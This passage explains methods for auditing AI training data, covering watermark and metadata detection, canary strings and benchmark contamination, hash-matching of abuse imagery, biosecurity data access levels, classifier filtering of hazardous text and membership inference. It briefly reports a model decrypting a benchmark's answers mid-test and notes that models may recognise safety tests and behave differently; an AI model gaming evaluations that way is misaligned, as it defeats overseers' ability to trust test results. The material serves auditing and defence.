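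Rolm-OCR, an open model that reads text in images, had the best overall result. It found 59% of the watermarks, and 51% of the images it flagged had one. If it flagged 1,000 images in a similar corpus, about 508 would have a watermark, and it would have missed about 350 others. An auditor could use these rates to estimate the total number of watermarked images, but would have to look at each flagged image before naming it in a report.

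The watermark scores that come with some datasets are no more reliable. LAION-5B, a dataset of captioned image links, includes an estimated probability that each image has a watermark. Lee and colleagues checked 1,308 of its images by hand. At the usual threshold, the scores identified 51% of the watermarked images, and 66% of the images they flagged had none.

The researchers also read the terms of use of the 50 domains that supplied the most images. About 60% of the samples from these domains came from hosts whose terms prohibit scraping, but only 3.2% came from hosts whose terms also mention AI. The 50 domains supply about 45% of all samples, so the researchers found that scraping was prohibited for roughly a quarter of all samples. They did not check the terms of the domains that supplied the other 55% or so.

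Even that quarter is uncertain because the terms belong to the image hosts. Delivery networks supplied 27.1% of the samples from the top 50 domains, and website hosting services another 18.6%. You cannot tell from the terms of Amazon's storage service, for example, whether a photographer who stores pictures there allows scraping. The photographer's own site might be stricter or more permissive than the host.

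The hosts' robots.txt files raise the same difficulty. Hosts that completely barred GPTBot supplied 538,431 samples, about a quarter of the samples from the top 50 domains. But someone downloading CommonPool with ordinary software does not use the name GPTBot, so a rule for that name does not cover the download.

Hosts that barred CCBot completely supplied another large group, 313,920 samples, which overlaps with the first. Lee and colleagues suspect that the owners added the rule after Common Crawl had collected the addresses that CommonPool uses. Some hosts may instead have barred CCBot all along, since CCBot could record an image's address from a page on another domain without visiting the image's host. Archived robots.txt files from the hosts could show which explanation is right.

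### What the formula can and cannot tell the auditor

The share of relevant items that an audit finds is coverage × survival × detection rate. These studies started from the corpus, so they could count only the marks that had survived. The table therefore combines coverage and survival and gives all shares as percentages of the whole corpus or sample.

| Signal | Coverage × survival | Detection rate | Found |
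|---|---|---|---|
| Robots.txt refusal in English web text, by the rules of January 2025 | Unknown, at least 8% | Unknown | 8% of tokens |
| EXIF copyright field | Unknown, at least 2.27% | Unknown, probably near 100% | 2.27% of images |
| Visible watermark | About 11.1% (9% to 13%) | 59%, with Rolm-OCR | 6.6% of images |
| Opt-out on the page, where the dataset stores only the image's address | Coverage unknown, survival 0% unless the auditor recovers the page | Unknown | None |

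The watermark figure is 11.1% × 59.4% = 6.6%. To convert it into a share of the restricted images, the auditor also needs to know r, the share of all images that are restricted, which nobody has measured. If every watermarked image is restricted, the audit finds 6.6% ÷ r of the restricted images, which is about 20% if a third of all images are restricted and 6.6% if all of them are.

An auditor needs access to the originals to separate coverage from survival. Suppose a picture agency recognises 1,000 of its photographs in the corpus and supplies the originals. If 400 of the originals have a copyright field but only 100 of the copies do, coverage is 40% and survival is 25%. A perfect metadata search would then find 10% of the agency's photographs. Those rates would apply only to that agency and the route its pictures took. Pictures from a portfolio site or a social network could have quite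 different rates.

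## Canary strings and the leakage of benchmarks

A canary string is part of a document's text, so it can remain in a corpus that no longer includes the page's header, address and metadata. Canary strings are used mainly in benchmarks, whose developers want to keep the questions out of training data.

### Why a leaked test raises the score

If a model can recall the answers to leaked questions, its score on the whole test becomes:

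measured score = a + s × (b − a)

A model's score on a partly leaked benchmark is (1 − s)a + sb, where a is its accuracy on unseen questions, b is its accuracy on leaked ones, and s is the share of questions that leaked. If a quarter of the questions leaked, a model that answers 60% of unseen questions and 90% of leaked ones correctly scores 67.5%. It would rank above a model that saw none of the questions in training and answers 65% correctly.

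A model's working sometimes shows that it is recalling an answer. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November 2025, gives an example from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest for American high school students. The question asks for m + n, where m/n is a probability in lowest terms. The model mistakenly excluded the empty set twice and arrived at 27,903/32,768, which would make the sum 60,671. It still answered 237, which is correct because the right fraction is 27,904/32,768, or 109/128. Anthropic interprets this jump as a sign of memorisation.

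The effect on a whole test is harder to measure. In *GAPERON*, a report on a family of French and English models, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) searched the training data of two predecessors of Olmo 3 for questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. They found the exact text of 1% of the questions in OLMo-1's data and 24% in OLMo-2's. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model scored 6.2 points higher on the matched questions than on the rest. If recall explained the entire gap, the leak would have raised its overall score by 0.24 × 6.2, or about 1.5 points.

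Recall may explain only part of the gap. Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of 8.4 points on the same questions, possibly because its training data also contained them or because they are easier. Some matches were false, since a question such as "Which of the following statements is true?" appears on many unrelated pages.

*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) points out that earlier studies of contamination mainly used classification or multiple-choice questions, while the field is moving to tests in which the model writes out an answer.

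### How developers and auditors use the string

The best-known canary string belongs to BIG-bench, a large 2022 collection of tasks for language models. The string was meant to appear in every task file and in discussions of the benchmark, so that developers could search their corpus for it and delete every document that contained it. After training, an auditor can ask the model for the string. If the model reproduces it, the filter failed or the developer never ran one.

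Filtering and auditing favor different canary strings. A filter works best with a string that developers already look for. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, many later benchmarks built their own strings around BIG-bench's so that a filter for the old string would catch them too. An auditor, however, learns more from a string that only one benchmark uses, because a shared string doesn't show which benchmark leaked. A combined string can serve both purposes if the added part is long and random.

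A canary string is also the same for everyone who downloads the document, so unlike the facts that Seiden and colleagues served to individual crawlers, it cannot show who made the copy.

Some authors put canary strings in documents about AI safety. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, has its own string, and some blog posts about evaluations carry BIG-bench's. One reason is that a model that has read how a safety test works might recognise the test and behave differently during it. Anthropic writes that it removed documents containing either string from Claude Opus 4.5's training data, sometimes along with associated documents. Whether the model saw a test or a discussion of one matters less for a safety document, because its author wanted to keep the discussion out too.

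### Models that repeat BIG-bench's string

jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024), a blog post from October of that year, relays a finding that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4-base, a version of GPT-4 without chat training, both reproduce the string. In November 2025 Alice Blair reported in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* that Google's new Gemini 3 Pro could do so reliably. Her follow-up, *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, adds Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4.5.

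| Model | Released | Developer's account |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | OpenAI said that parts of BIG-bench had entered the training data by mistake |
| Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | March and June 2024 | None in these reports |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Google filters out the contents of tests, not documents with the string |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Anthropic says it filtered on the string, which leaves the result unexplained |

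A lucky guess can't explain these results. A standard random identifier has 32 hexadecimal digits, or 128 bits. The format fixes 6 of these, which leaves 122 random bits, so the chance that one guess is right is:

1 / 2¹²² ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻³⁷

Even a billion guesses would have only about a 2 × 10⁻²⁸ chance of success. An auditor can therefore give the model the first eight digits, because the remaining 90 random bits still keep the chance of a correct guess below one in 10²⁷.

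An auditor has to rule out that the model looked the canary string up. When one user asked for the string in Meta's app, the app searched the web. The user then tried Llama 3.1 405B on a site that, as far as they knew, gave models no tools, and the model returned the correct string.

A model's failure to produce the string is much weaker evidence about its training data. The same user found that GPT-4o mini seemed to recognise the benchmark only when the question wrote its name as "BIG-bench", with those capitals. A model may also decline to answer, or have seen the string too rarely to recite it. In that case an auditor can still test statistically whether the model assigns the string an unusually high probability.

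### What a repeated string proves

If a model correctly gives the canary string, and the auditor has ruled out that it got the string from a search or the prompt, the model must have trained on at least one document containing the string. That document may have been a forum thread about BIG-bench rather than the benchmark itself.

Google's explanation makes this quite likely for Gemini. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reports that Dave Orr of Google confirmed the company looks for the contents of tests instead of the string. A thread that quotes the string but no test questions would pass such a filter. Blair first concluded that Google "likely trained on a broad set of benchmark data", but the string alone is not enough evidence for that.

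In her follow-up, Blair argues that Google's method is weaker than filtering on the string because it would miss benchmarks that Google had not thought to exclude, and blog posts in which a model works through test problems. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini, apparently Orr himself, replied that the method catches test questions whether or not the string is present, and that he would use both methods if it were up to him. Using both seems right. Searching for a test's contents requires a copy of the test, whereas searching for the string can catch tests the developer has never heard of but misses any text that lacks the string.

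Claude Opus 4.5 is more puzzling because Anthropic did filter on the string. According to the model's system card, unusual formatting let some test documents through the filters. A line break in the middle of the identifier could have had that effect, but this is a guess, and Blair thinks Anthropic's public statements are not enough to reconstruct what happened.

Evidence of leakage is stronger if the model can also reproduce the test. According to findings relayed by jmason.ie, GPT-4-base exactly reproduced large portions of the code for four of 19 BIG-bench tasks, including one on simple arithmetic. Together with OpenAI's admission, this is good evidence that test files were in the training data. It doesn't support the post's further conclusion that leakage explains why models do so well on benchmarks. Testing that would require comparing the model's scores on leaked and unseen questions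 of equal difficulty.

### AgentFairBench's detection rule

A model might reproduce a canary string with a wrong character or a missing one, so an auditor needs a rule for what counts as a match. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, give one. Their benchmark tests whether AI agents treat job applicants, borrowers and patients differently depending on their names. People who submit results also send in the model's outputs, and software searches these in two stages:

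1. It looks for an exact match, ignoring capitals and extra spaces.
2. It slides a window of 28 characters, the length of the string, across the output. For each position it counts the edits (inserted, deleted or replaced characters) needed to turn the window into the string, and keeps the closest match.

The second stage uses this measure:

similarity = 1 − edits / 28

The software flags the submission if the similarity reaches 0.85. Four edits give 0.857, which is enough, and five give 0.821, which isn't.

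To measure false alarms, the researchers ran the rule on 528 texts that models had written without seeing the string. The rule flagged none, and the highest similarity was 0.308. With a sample this size, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.6% per text. The researchers do not report how often the rule misses a model that did train on the string.

They also calculate that random text would match the string at a given position with a probability of about 1.9 × 10⁻³⁴, but they trust the measured rate more. They are right to, because most of the string isn't random. Its first 22 characters are the benchmark's name, the word "canary" and two hyphens, and only the last six look arbitrary. If an auditor asked a model directly for AgentFairBench's canary string, the model could infer the first 22 characters and guess the rest. Two correct characters among the last six would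 then be enough to trigger a flag. If those six are hexadecimal digits, random guesses would do this about 5% of the time.

This hardly matters for screening submissions, since the outputs are decisions and scores. For direct questions, an auditor should require an exact match, because a guess at six hexadecimal digits would be right only once in 16.8 million attempts. A string with 122 random bits would avoid the problem.

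The placement of the string also limits what a flag can prove. The researchers attached it to every item in the unpublished part of the test, but they also printed it in their public code repository, so a model that repeats it may have trained only on the repository. They argue that the unpublished part must have leaked if the model's developer never had access to the repository, but that is hard to establish when the repository is public. A second string that appeared only in the unpublished items would show whether those items had leaked.

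Morla and colleagues acknowledge the rule's limits, calling the canary "a tripwire, not a contamination test". A submitter could have pasted the repository into the prompt, and a model can learn from paraphrased questions that never carried the string.

### How questions get past the string

In an audit for benchmark questions, coverage is the share of tests that contain a canary string. There seems to be no published figure for this share, but an auditor could calculate it for a particular model by downloading the tests that its developer reports and searching their files for the strings. The auditor would still know little about how many leaked copies carry the string, because someone who copies questions into a study guide has no reason to include it. Godey and colleagues traced many of MMLU's electrical engineering questions to an educational website that published them with answers and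 explanations. The site's pages were part of OLMo-2's training data.

Developers who search training data for the test questions themselves face a similar difficulty. Besides filtering on canary strings, Anthropic removed documents that contained at least five exact question-answer pairs from a test. For longer tests, it compared every run of 20 consecutive tokens and removed documents that shared more than 40% of these runs with a test.

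A few changed words can defeat the second check. A passage of 200 tokens contains 181 runs of 20 consecutive tokens. If a copy replaces six tokens spaced well apart, each replacement breaks 20 runs, so 61 of the 181 (34%) remain and the copy stays in the corpus. A translation would normally share hardly any runs with the original. Anthropic's investigation found that reworded AIME questions, official solutions and answers written by models had survived all its filters. Anthropic now suggests that people add canary strings when they publish tests or models' answers to them.

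Filters for text quality can make a leak worse. Godey and colleagues tested this by hiding 35 benchmark items among 99,965 ordinary web documents. Each item was a separate document with a question, the solution and any answer choices. Fifteen came from MMLU, ten from GSM8K (school mathematics) and ten from GPQA (graduate-level science). Four classifiers then ranked all 100,000 documents by text quality.

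The classifier used to select OLMo-2's training data placed all 25 MMLU and GSM8K items in the top 5% of a 100,000-document corpus. A developer who kept only that 5% would raise the items' share of the corpus from 25 in 100,000 to 25 in 5,000, making one 20 times as likely to appear in any given batch of training text. The classifier probably favoured the items because its examples of good text were synthetic instructions and popular answers from a Reddit forum that explains things simply, and both resemble solved test questions. The researchers' own classifier, trained on broader criteria, did not noticeably favour the items.

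The 20-fold figure measures exposure, not scores, and it comes from cleanly formatted items. A question buried in a long web page might rank lower. The researchers suggest that this effect explains why the share of matched MMLU questions rose from 1% to 24% between the two OLMo versions, though the corpora also differ in other ways.

None of these safeguards works against a developer who wants to train on test data, since deleting a canary string takes one command. To find out what such a developer would gain, Godey and colleagues continued training their 8-billion-parameter model on a mix that included test questions and answers. The gain was smaller than they had expected. Test data had to make up 16% of the mix before the model matched the average score of Qwen-2-7B, a model of similar size, and larger shares still did not produce perfect scores. The quality of the model's stories declined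 moderately.

Fresh tests did not clearly expose the cheating either. On CareQA, a medical test that was not in the mix, the model's score rose from 39.4% to 56.3%. An auditor who expected a contaminated model to do badly on unseen tests could therefore have cleared this one.

Developers also have a reason to leave accidentally leaked test questions in their training data. The Gaperon team decided not to remove them, partly because it would be comparing its models with others whose developers had not removed them thoroughly.

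### Encrypted, private and renewed tests

Authors who don't want to depend on developers' filters can keep the readable questions away from crawlers, or replace them before they leak.

| Protection | What it depends on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Canary string | Developers filter, and copies keep the string | Copies often lack it |
| Encryption | Nobody posts the decrypted text | The key is often public, so that researchers can run the test |
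| Private questions | The people who run the test keep them secret | Outsiders cannot inspect the questions |
| Renewed questions | The questions are newer than the training data | They age quickly, and scores from different editions are hard to compare |

Encrypting a benchmark stops crawlers from collecting readable questions by accident, but it offers less protection when the model under test can browse the web and run code. Claude Opus 4.6 decrypted the answers to the BrowseComp benchmark while taking it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*.

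Private questions give stronger protection. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, publishes some and scores models on others that it keeps private. Anthropic (2026) states in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it trained the model on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The model scored 94% on ARC-AGI-1 when the foundation tested it on private puzzles. It can't have reached that score by reciting the public ones, but practice on the same type of puzzle may well have helped.

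When a benchmark's questions are secret, readers have to trust whoever holds them. AgentFairBench reduces this problem by publishing a hash of each private item and one of the whole file, so an outsider who later receives the file can check that nobody has swapped a question. The hashes don't show whether the questions are good. Secrecy also protects the questions only when the maintainers can run the model themselves, and AgentFairBench reports only scores from its own runs, which nobody else has verified.

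Renewing a test's questions protects it for as long as they stay newer than the training data. Fresh questions can also reveal an earlier leak. Some Phi and Mistral models did worse on new school mathematics problems modelled on GSM8K than on the originals, while GPT, Gemini and Claude models did about as well on both. But a new edition can lose its advantage within months. The 2025 AIME took place in February, and reworded versions of its questions were in the training data of a model released that November. Claude Opus 4.6 later scored 99.79% on the same edition, and Anthropic warned that contamination may have inflated the result. For a cleaner score, an auditor would need a contest held after the developer finished collecting the training data.

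## Finding hazardous material that carries no marker

Some benchmark authors add canary strings so that developers can recognise their files. The author of a virology paper has little reason to do the same, and someone who posts instructions for a weapon has good reason not to. Permission signals don't identify hazardous material either, because a publisher's licence record shows who may reuse an article but not whether the article is dangerous.

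When hazardous material carries no marker, the auditor has to compare the corpus with a list of known files, check whether any of it came from a restricted database, or run a classifier on the text itself.

### Matching files against lists of known material

Lists of known files have worked best for images. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, December 2023) describes a search for child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset partly used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Thiel's team compared the dataset's images with fingerprints that child-protection organisations keep of reported abuse images. The researchers did not view the images, which most US institutions may not legally do even for research, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

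Thiel mainly used Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which matches pictures by their appearance, along with exact hashes, searches for pictures similar to known ones, and classifiers. Gizmodo reported that PhotoDNA flagged 3,226 suspected instances. Outside organisations validated 1,008 images. The material came from many kinds of site, including mainstream social media, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. Blocking a few notorious domains would therefore not have kept it out.

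LAION withdrew the dataset at once and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) explains that it had computed a hash of each image in early 2023, to stop anyone from slipping false samples into the dataset. It compared these hashes with 16.2 million from the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and with 3,114 from Thiel, and removed the 2,236 links that matched. Nobody had to open a link, so the method worked even for images that websites had since deleted. LAION thinks more than half of the 2,236 links were already dead.

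Exact hashes miss any picture that someone has resized, cropped or saved again. Thiel's 3,114 hashes produced only 1,714 matches. LAION doesn't explain the shortfall, but some hosts may have altered their files between the two downloads. PhotoDNA tolerates such changes, but auditors need the image itself to compute the fingerprint, so they can't use it on images that have been deleted.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the links to suspected material that its partners knew about. The dataset could still have contained altered copies or images that nobody had reported. Thiel's search had found new candidates of this kind, which outside organisations then verified. As a precaution, LAION also removed about 65 million entries whose image a classifier had rated as probably explicit and whose text contained suspicious keywords. These entries made up 1.1% of the dataset, or about 29,000 for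 every link on the lists.

An auditor of a text corpus would need a comparable list of hazardous documents, but none seems to exist. Reviewers can usually agree on which sexual images of children to list, because such images are illegal in almost any context. They might disagree about a virology paper, which may help both a vaccine developer and an attacker. Exact hashes would also work badly for text, because two extraction programs rarely produce identical text from the same web page. Deduplication signatures would still match text with small differences, but not a paraphrase or a translation.

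### Access levels for new pathogen data

Another approach is to restrict dangerous data before a crawler can copy them. More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on a narrow range of biological data, similar to those for health records, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). The proposal appeared in *Science* as *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026). A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs):

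| Level | Data covered | Proposed controls |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All other biological data, which is the vast majority | None, though monitoring is optional |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Identity checks, hardware keys and watermarks |
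| BDL-3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility, for virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of each use, and work inside a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants with enhanced traits, from families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening of users in advance, and the strictest version of the secure environment |

In a secure environment, researchers bring their software to the data and take out only results that someone has checked. If they train a model there on highly hazardous data, the weights stay inside.

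The lead scientist would choose the level before collecting any data, ideally with a simple tool, and an institutional or regional committee would review the choice by a guaranteed deadline. The US Congress would create a Pathogen Data Board to write the rules and to review the most worrying types of experiment itself. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would cover private companies as well as government grantees, but would apply only to data created after they took effect.

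There is some evidence that withholding data works. Two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, did worse on tasks involving certain viruses when their developers left out data on those viruses. Bloomfield and colleagues are less sure that they have set the boundaries between levels correctly. They assume that laboratory measurements of a virus's traits matter more than its genetic sequence, but some models already use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will spread. If such models keep improving, the sequences in BDL-1 might need stronger protection.

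The main objection from open-science advocates is that access controls would delay research. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the levels would have worked early in the pandemic, when laboratories around the world needed data on a new virus. The proposal would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This answers much of the objection, but somebody still has to decide whether an outbreak is significant, which is hardest to judge in the first weeks.

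Ordinary research could suffer too. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that committees at the US National Institutes of Health sometimes take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, and that scientists have found some decisions arbitrary. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, complains that US biological data are already "highly siloed", although he also proposes a form of managed access. The proposal may also be hard to reconcile with the Trump administration's push for speed. Axios points to the Genesis Mission, a White House project to train AI systems on very large scientific datasets.

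An auditor could use the levels as hazard markers. If a BDL-3 record turned up in a corpus, the auditor could check the access log to see who had been able to use it. Data providers could also plant decoys, which are false records that look real. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest decoys for detecting intruders, but an auditor could also search a corpus for them, much like canary strings. None of this would help with data that are already public. The levels also classify research data rather than prose, so a web page that explains a dangerous method would probably have no level.

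### Filtering a corpus with classifiers

Most training text is prose from the open web, which a developer or auditor has to judge by its content. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed public account of doing this in *Deep Ignorance*. They removed text on sensitive biology from a corpus and trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models on what was left.

Their filter has two stages:

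1. A program looks for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from 15,231 biology papers. It passes any document with fewer than two of these terms.
2. A small language model, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, reads the rest and scores them. The developer removes those above a chosen threshold.

The labelled examples of sensitive text were ordinary papers from PubMed. This shows how little a document's source or licence would have helped.

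The researchers tested several combinations. The strong filter skipped the second stage and removed every document with at least two listed terms. The weak filter did the same for the main training data but used both stages for a smaller set of high-quality text used at the end of training.

| Filter | Removed from main data | Removed from final data | Score on sensitive biology | Score on general tests |
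|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 8.42% | 9.36% | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 8.42% | 4.96% | 30.4% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score about 25% on the biology questions, so the strong filter removed about two thirds of the model's advantage over guessing. General ability barely changed, and the weak filter's apparent gain comes almost entirely from one reading test. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, even in its most demanding version.

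The filters removed a lot of harmless text, including a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that COVID-19 had cut short and a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave. The list of terms caught 98% of the sensitive test documents, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were sensitive. More than a third of the test documents were sensitive, a far higher share than on the web, so a larger share of its flags would be wrong on web text.

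O'Brien and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge related to biological threats, so the scores don't measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The filtered models could still use sensitive information when a prompt supplied it. Further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text restored some of the missing knowledge, although the filtered models resisted this far better than models given safety training after pretraining.

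*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic filtered pretraining data for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers compared six classifiers on documents that a language model had written for the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best, scoring 0.96 on F1, a measure that combines missed documents and false alarms (1 is perfect). A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94. Only the small model needed little enough compute to scan the whole corpus.

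With the small model as the filter, accuracy on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant loss on other tests. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet added as a second check, the model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than it did without any filter. Chen and colleagues suspect the cause is that real web pages differ too much from the artificial test documents. An auditor should therefore test a classifier on documents from the corpus itself before relying on its error rates.

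Later work has improved on whole-document filtering. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. This did less damage to other abilities than removing whole documents, and it became more effective as models grew. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to confine sensitive knowledge to certain parameters, which the developer can then delete. This method works better than filtering when a classifier has mislabelled some of the documents.

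It is unclear how long the effect of filtering lasts once others can train the model. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found that filtering out viral proteins weakened larger models more, but that anyone with the missing data could reverse this for about $80 of computing. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, made relearning harder by suppressing medical knowledge during training. Their billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up as one made with filtering alone.

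These results are a reason for the auditor to examine every stage of training. A developer could filter the main corpus carefully and then put the knowledge back with a fine-tuning dataset less than a thousandth the size of that corpus.

### False alarms when hazards are rare

False alarms are a serious problem for an auditor, who has to identify the actual documents to report that a corpus contains hazardous material. They matter less to a developer, who loses little by deleting harmless documents by mistake.

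A hypothetical corpus of 100 million documents contains 100 hazardous ones. The auditor's classifier catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless documents.

| | Hazardous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | 100 | 99,999,900 |
| Flagged | 99 | 999,999 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 98,999,901 |

Only about one flag in 10,000 is correct. The general formula is:

share of flags that are correct = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

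Here p is the share of documents that are hazardous, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. If an expert needed two minutes per document, checking every flagged document would take about 33,000 hours, or some 17 years of full-time work. Checking a random sample wouldn't help much, since 1,000 flagged documents would most likely include no hazardous ones.

A stricter threshold makes the job manageable. Suppose the classifier then catches only 80% of hazardous documents but wrongly flags just one harmless document in 100,000. The auditor would have about 1,080 documents to read, 80 of them hazardous, but would miss 20 hazardous documents instead of one. That may be acceptable for showing that a developer's filter failed, but not for certifying that the corpus is clean.

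A second classifier can reduce false alarms, but by less than multiplying the two error rates would suggest, because the same features may mislead both classifiers. Both stages of O'Brien and colleagues' filter flagged a basketball article as sensitive, presumably because it mentioned the pandemic.

### Whether public labels would help misusers

Labeling each hazardous document would spare auditors most of this work, but it would also help misusers find the documents. O'Brien and colleagues argue that getting good data may be the main obstacle for someone who wants to restore a filtered model's dangerous knowledge, since computing power is cheap. They cite a cost of more than $200,000 for the set of papers and test questions they used, and expect a truly dangerous collection to be harder to assemble. Public labels would save a misuser much of that cost and effort. The researchers released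 their code and models but withheld the documents their filter had removed.

People sometimes use labels meant for avoiding unsafe images to find them. In a Hugging Face discussion, *Is this pre or post the stanford report for CSAM?*, a user wrote that LAION's public score for unsafe images was "quite useful" because they needed explicit pictures, though only legal ones.

The usual reply is that an organisation can keep the list private. The child-protection organisations gave LAION hashes, which nobody can turn back into pictures, so LAION could remove the links without learning what they showed. LAION removed tens of millions of entries, nearly all of them irrelevant, so that comparing the old and new datasets wouldn't expose the links that had matched. Other holders of the old dataset can delete the same entries without knowing which ones had matched a list.

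However, secrecy makes mistakes and abuse harder to detect. *Position* (2026) warns that tools for filtering training data can also serve censors who want to suppress particular facts or viewpoints. If a government added reports of a massacre to a secret list of hazardous documents, a developer who saw only hashes would delete them along with everything else on the list. A private list therefore needs reviewers who can see the documents and are independent of whoever compiled the list.

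The risk of labeling a document also depends on whether the document is freely available. A misuser who sees a public BDL-4 tag on a database record can learn that the record is valuable, but still has to get past the access controls. If the same tag were on an open web page, the misuser could use it to find the text and read it immediately. Visible labels would therefore make sense for restricted data, and private lists for everything that is already public.

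### What a standard hazard marker would need

A hazard marker would first need a definition of hazardous material that reviewers apply consistently. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise earlier US rules that asked scientists whether an experiment was "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, because the answer depended too much on who gave it. They want rules that name the virus families, types of data and quantities covered, but their own draft levels still use the phrase "reasonably anticipated". Hazardous prose would be even harder to define, because the danger may come from combining facts that are harmless separately.

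The marker would also have to record who assigned it, when, and under which version of the rules. Otherwise an auditor could not tell whether a developer should have known about the marker at the time of training. Authors would need a way to appeal, because a wrong marker could keep useful research out of many models.

Removal should apply to passages rather than whole documents where possible, so that a long review article isn't lost because of one paragraph. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) keeps the passage instead. A special token marks hazardous text during training, and the model learns to use that knowledge only when the token is present and to refuse otherwise. The developer's server controls the token, so users can't supply it. This protection would fail for a model whose weights are public, because anyone running it could insert the token.

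For text on the open web, the marker would have to be kept apart from the document, in a private list. Each entry would need a fingerprint that still matches after extraction and small edits. The list's keeper could share the fingerprints with developers and auditors under contract, and a developer could later offer proof that it had filtered its data against them.

Such a list would always lag behind the web, because reviewers can't add a document before they have seen it. Developers would need to keep fingerprints of everything they train on, so that auditors could repeat the search as the list grew. In 2024, LAION could not have identified images that websites had already deleted if it had not stored their hashes the year before.

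## Testing a finished model for what it was trained on

An auditor who has neither the corpus nor the developer's records can still query the model. With web search switched off, the auditor can measure how well the model predicts a text or try to get it to reproduce the text. Measuring predictions works much better if the text's owner planned for the test before publishing.

### How membership inference works

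Training lowers a model's loss on the texts in its corpus, so a text the model has seen should have a lower loss than a comparable text it has not. Long texts have higher total losses, so the auditor averages over the n tokens:

average loss = −(1/n) × [log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)]

An average loss of 2 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 14%. In the simplest test, the auditor computes the average loss for many texts that the model cannot have seen and sets a threshold that only 1% of them fall below. If the suspect text's loss is below that threshold, the auditor reports that the model was trained on it.

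Some texts, such as standard legal notices, are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen them. Several tests therefore adjust for how hard a text is to predict. The Zlib test compares the model's loss with how much ordinary software can compress the text, and the ratio test divides the loss by a second model's loss. Min-K% scores only the least predictable tokens, where a model that has not seen the text should do worst.

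Researchers usually report a test's AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen training text as more likely to have been used in training than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

### Why early results were too good

Early studies often treated old texts as members and texts written after the model's release as non-members. One widely used benchmark, WikiMIA, compares Wikipedia text from before 2017 with text from after 2023. A test can separate the two groups by subject alone, because an article about a 2023 election contains names that an older article doesn't. *SoK* (2024), a review of the field, checked six such datasets with a classifier that counted words, without using a model's output. It found strong differences between members and non-members in all six.

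In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) applied two of the early methods to books that they had randomly included in the training data or left out. The methods had reached AUCs of 0.86 and 0.88 in their original studies, but only 0.51 and 0.52 here. The researchers attribute the drop to the model's size, which was small for the amount of text it was trained on. The random assignment probably contributed too, since it removed any difference in date between the two groups of books.

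An auditor cannot correct for such differences afterwards, because they can shift a test's results in either direction. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the same unseen texts with closely matched training texts and with unmatched ones. On mathematical web pages, using the unmatched texts raised the AUC of the plain loss test by 0.29 and lowered that of the Zlib test by 0.31. The largest change for any method was 0.42.

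### What a valid false-positive rate requires

To accuse a developer, an auditor has to say how often the test would flag a text that the developer had not used. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that this is impossible for ordinary text. The auditor would need to know how the same model would have treated the text if the developer had left it out, and nobody outside the company can retrain a large model to see. Each substitute has a flaw:

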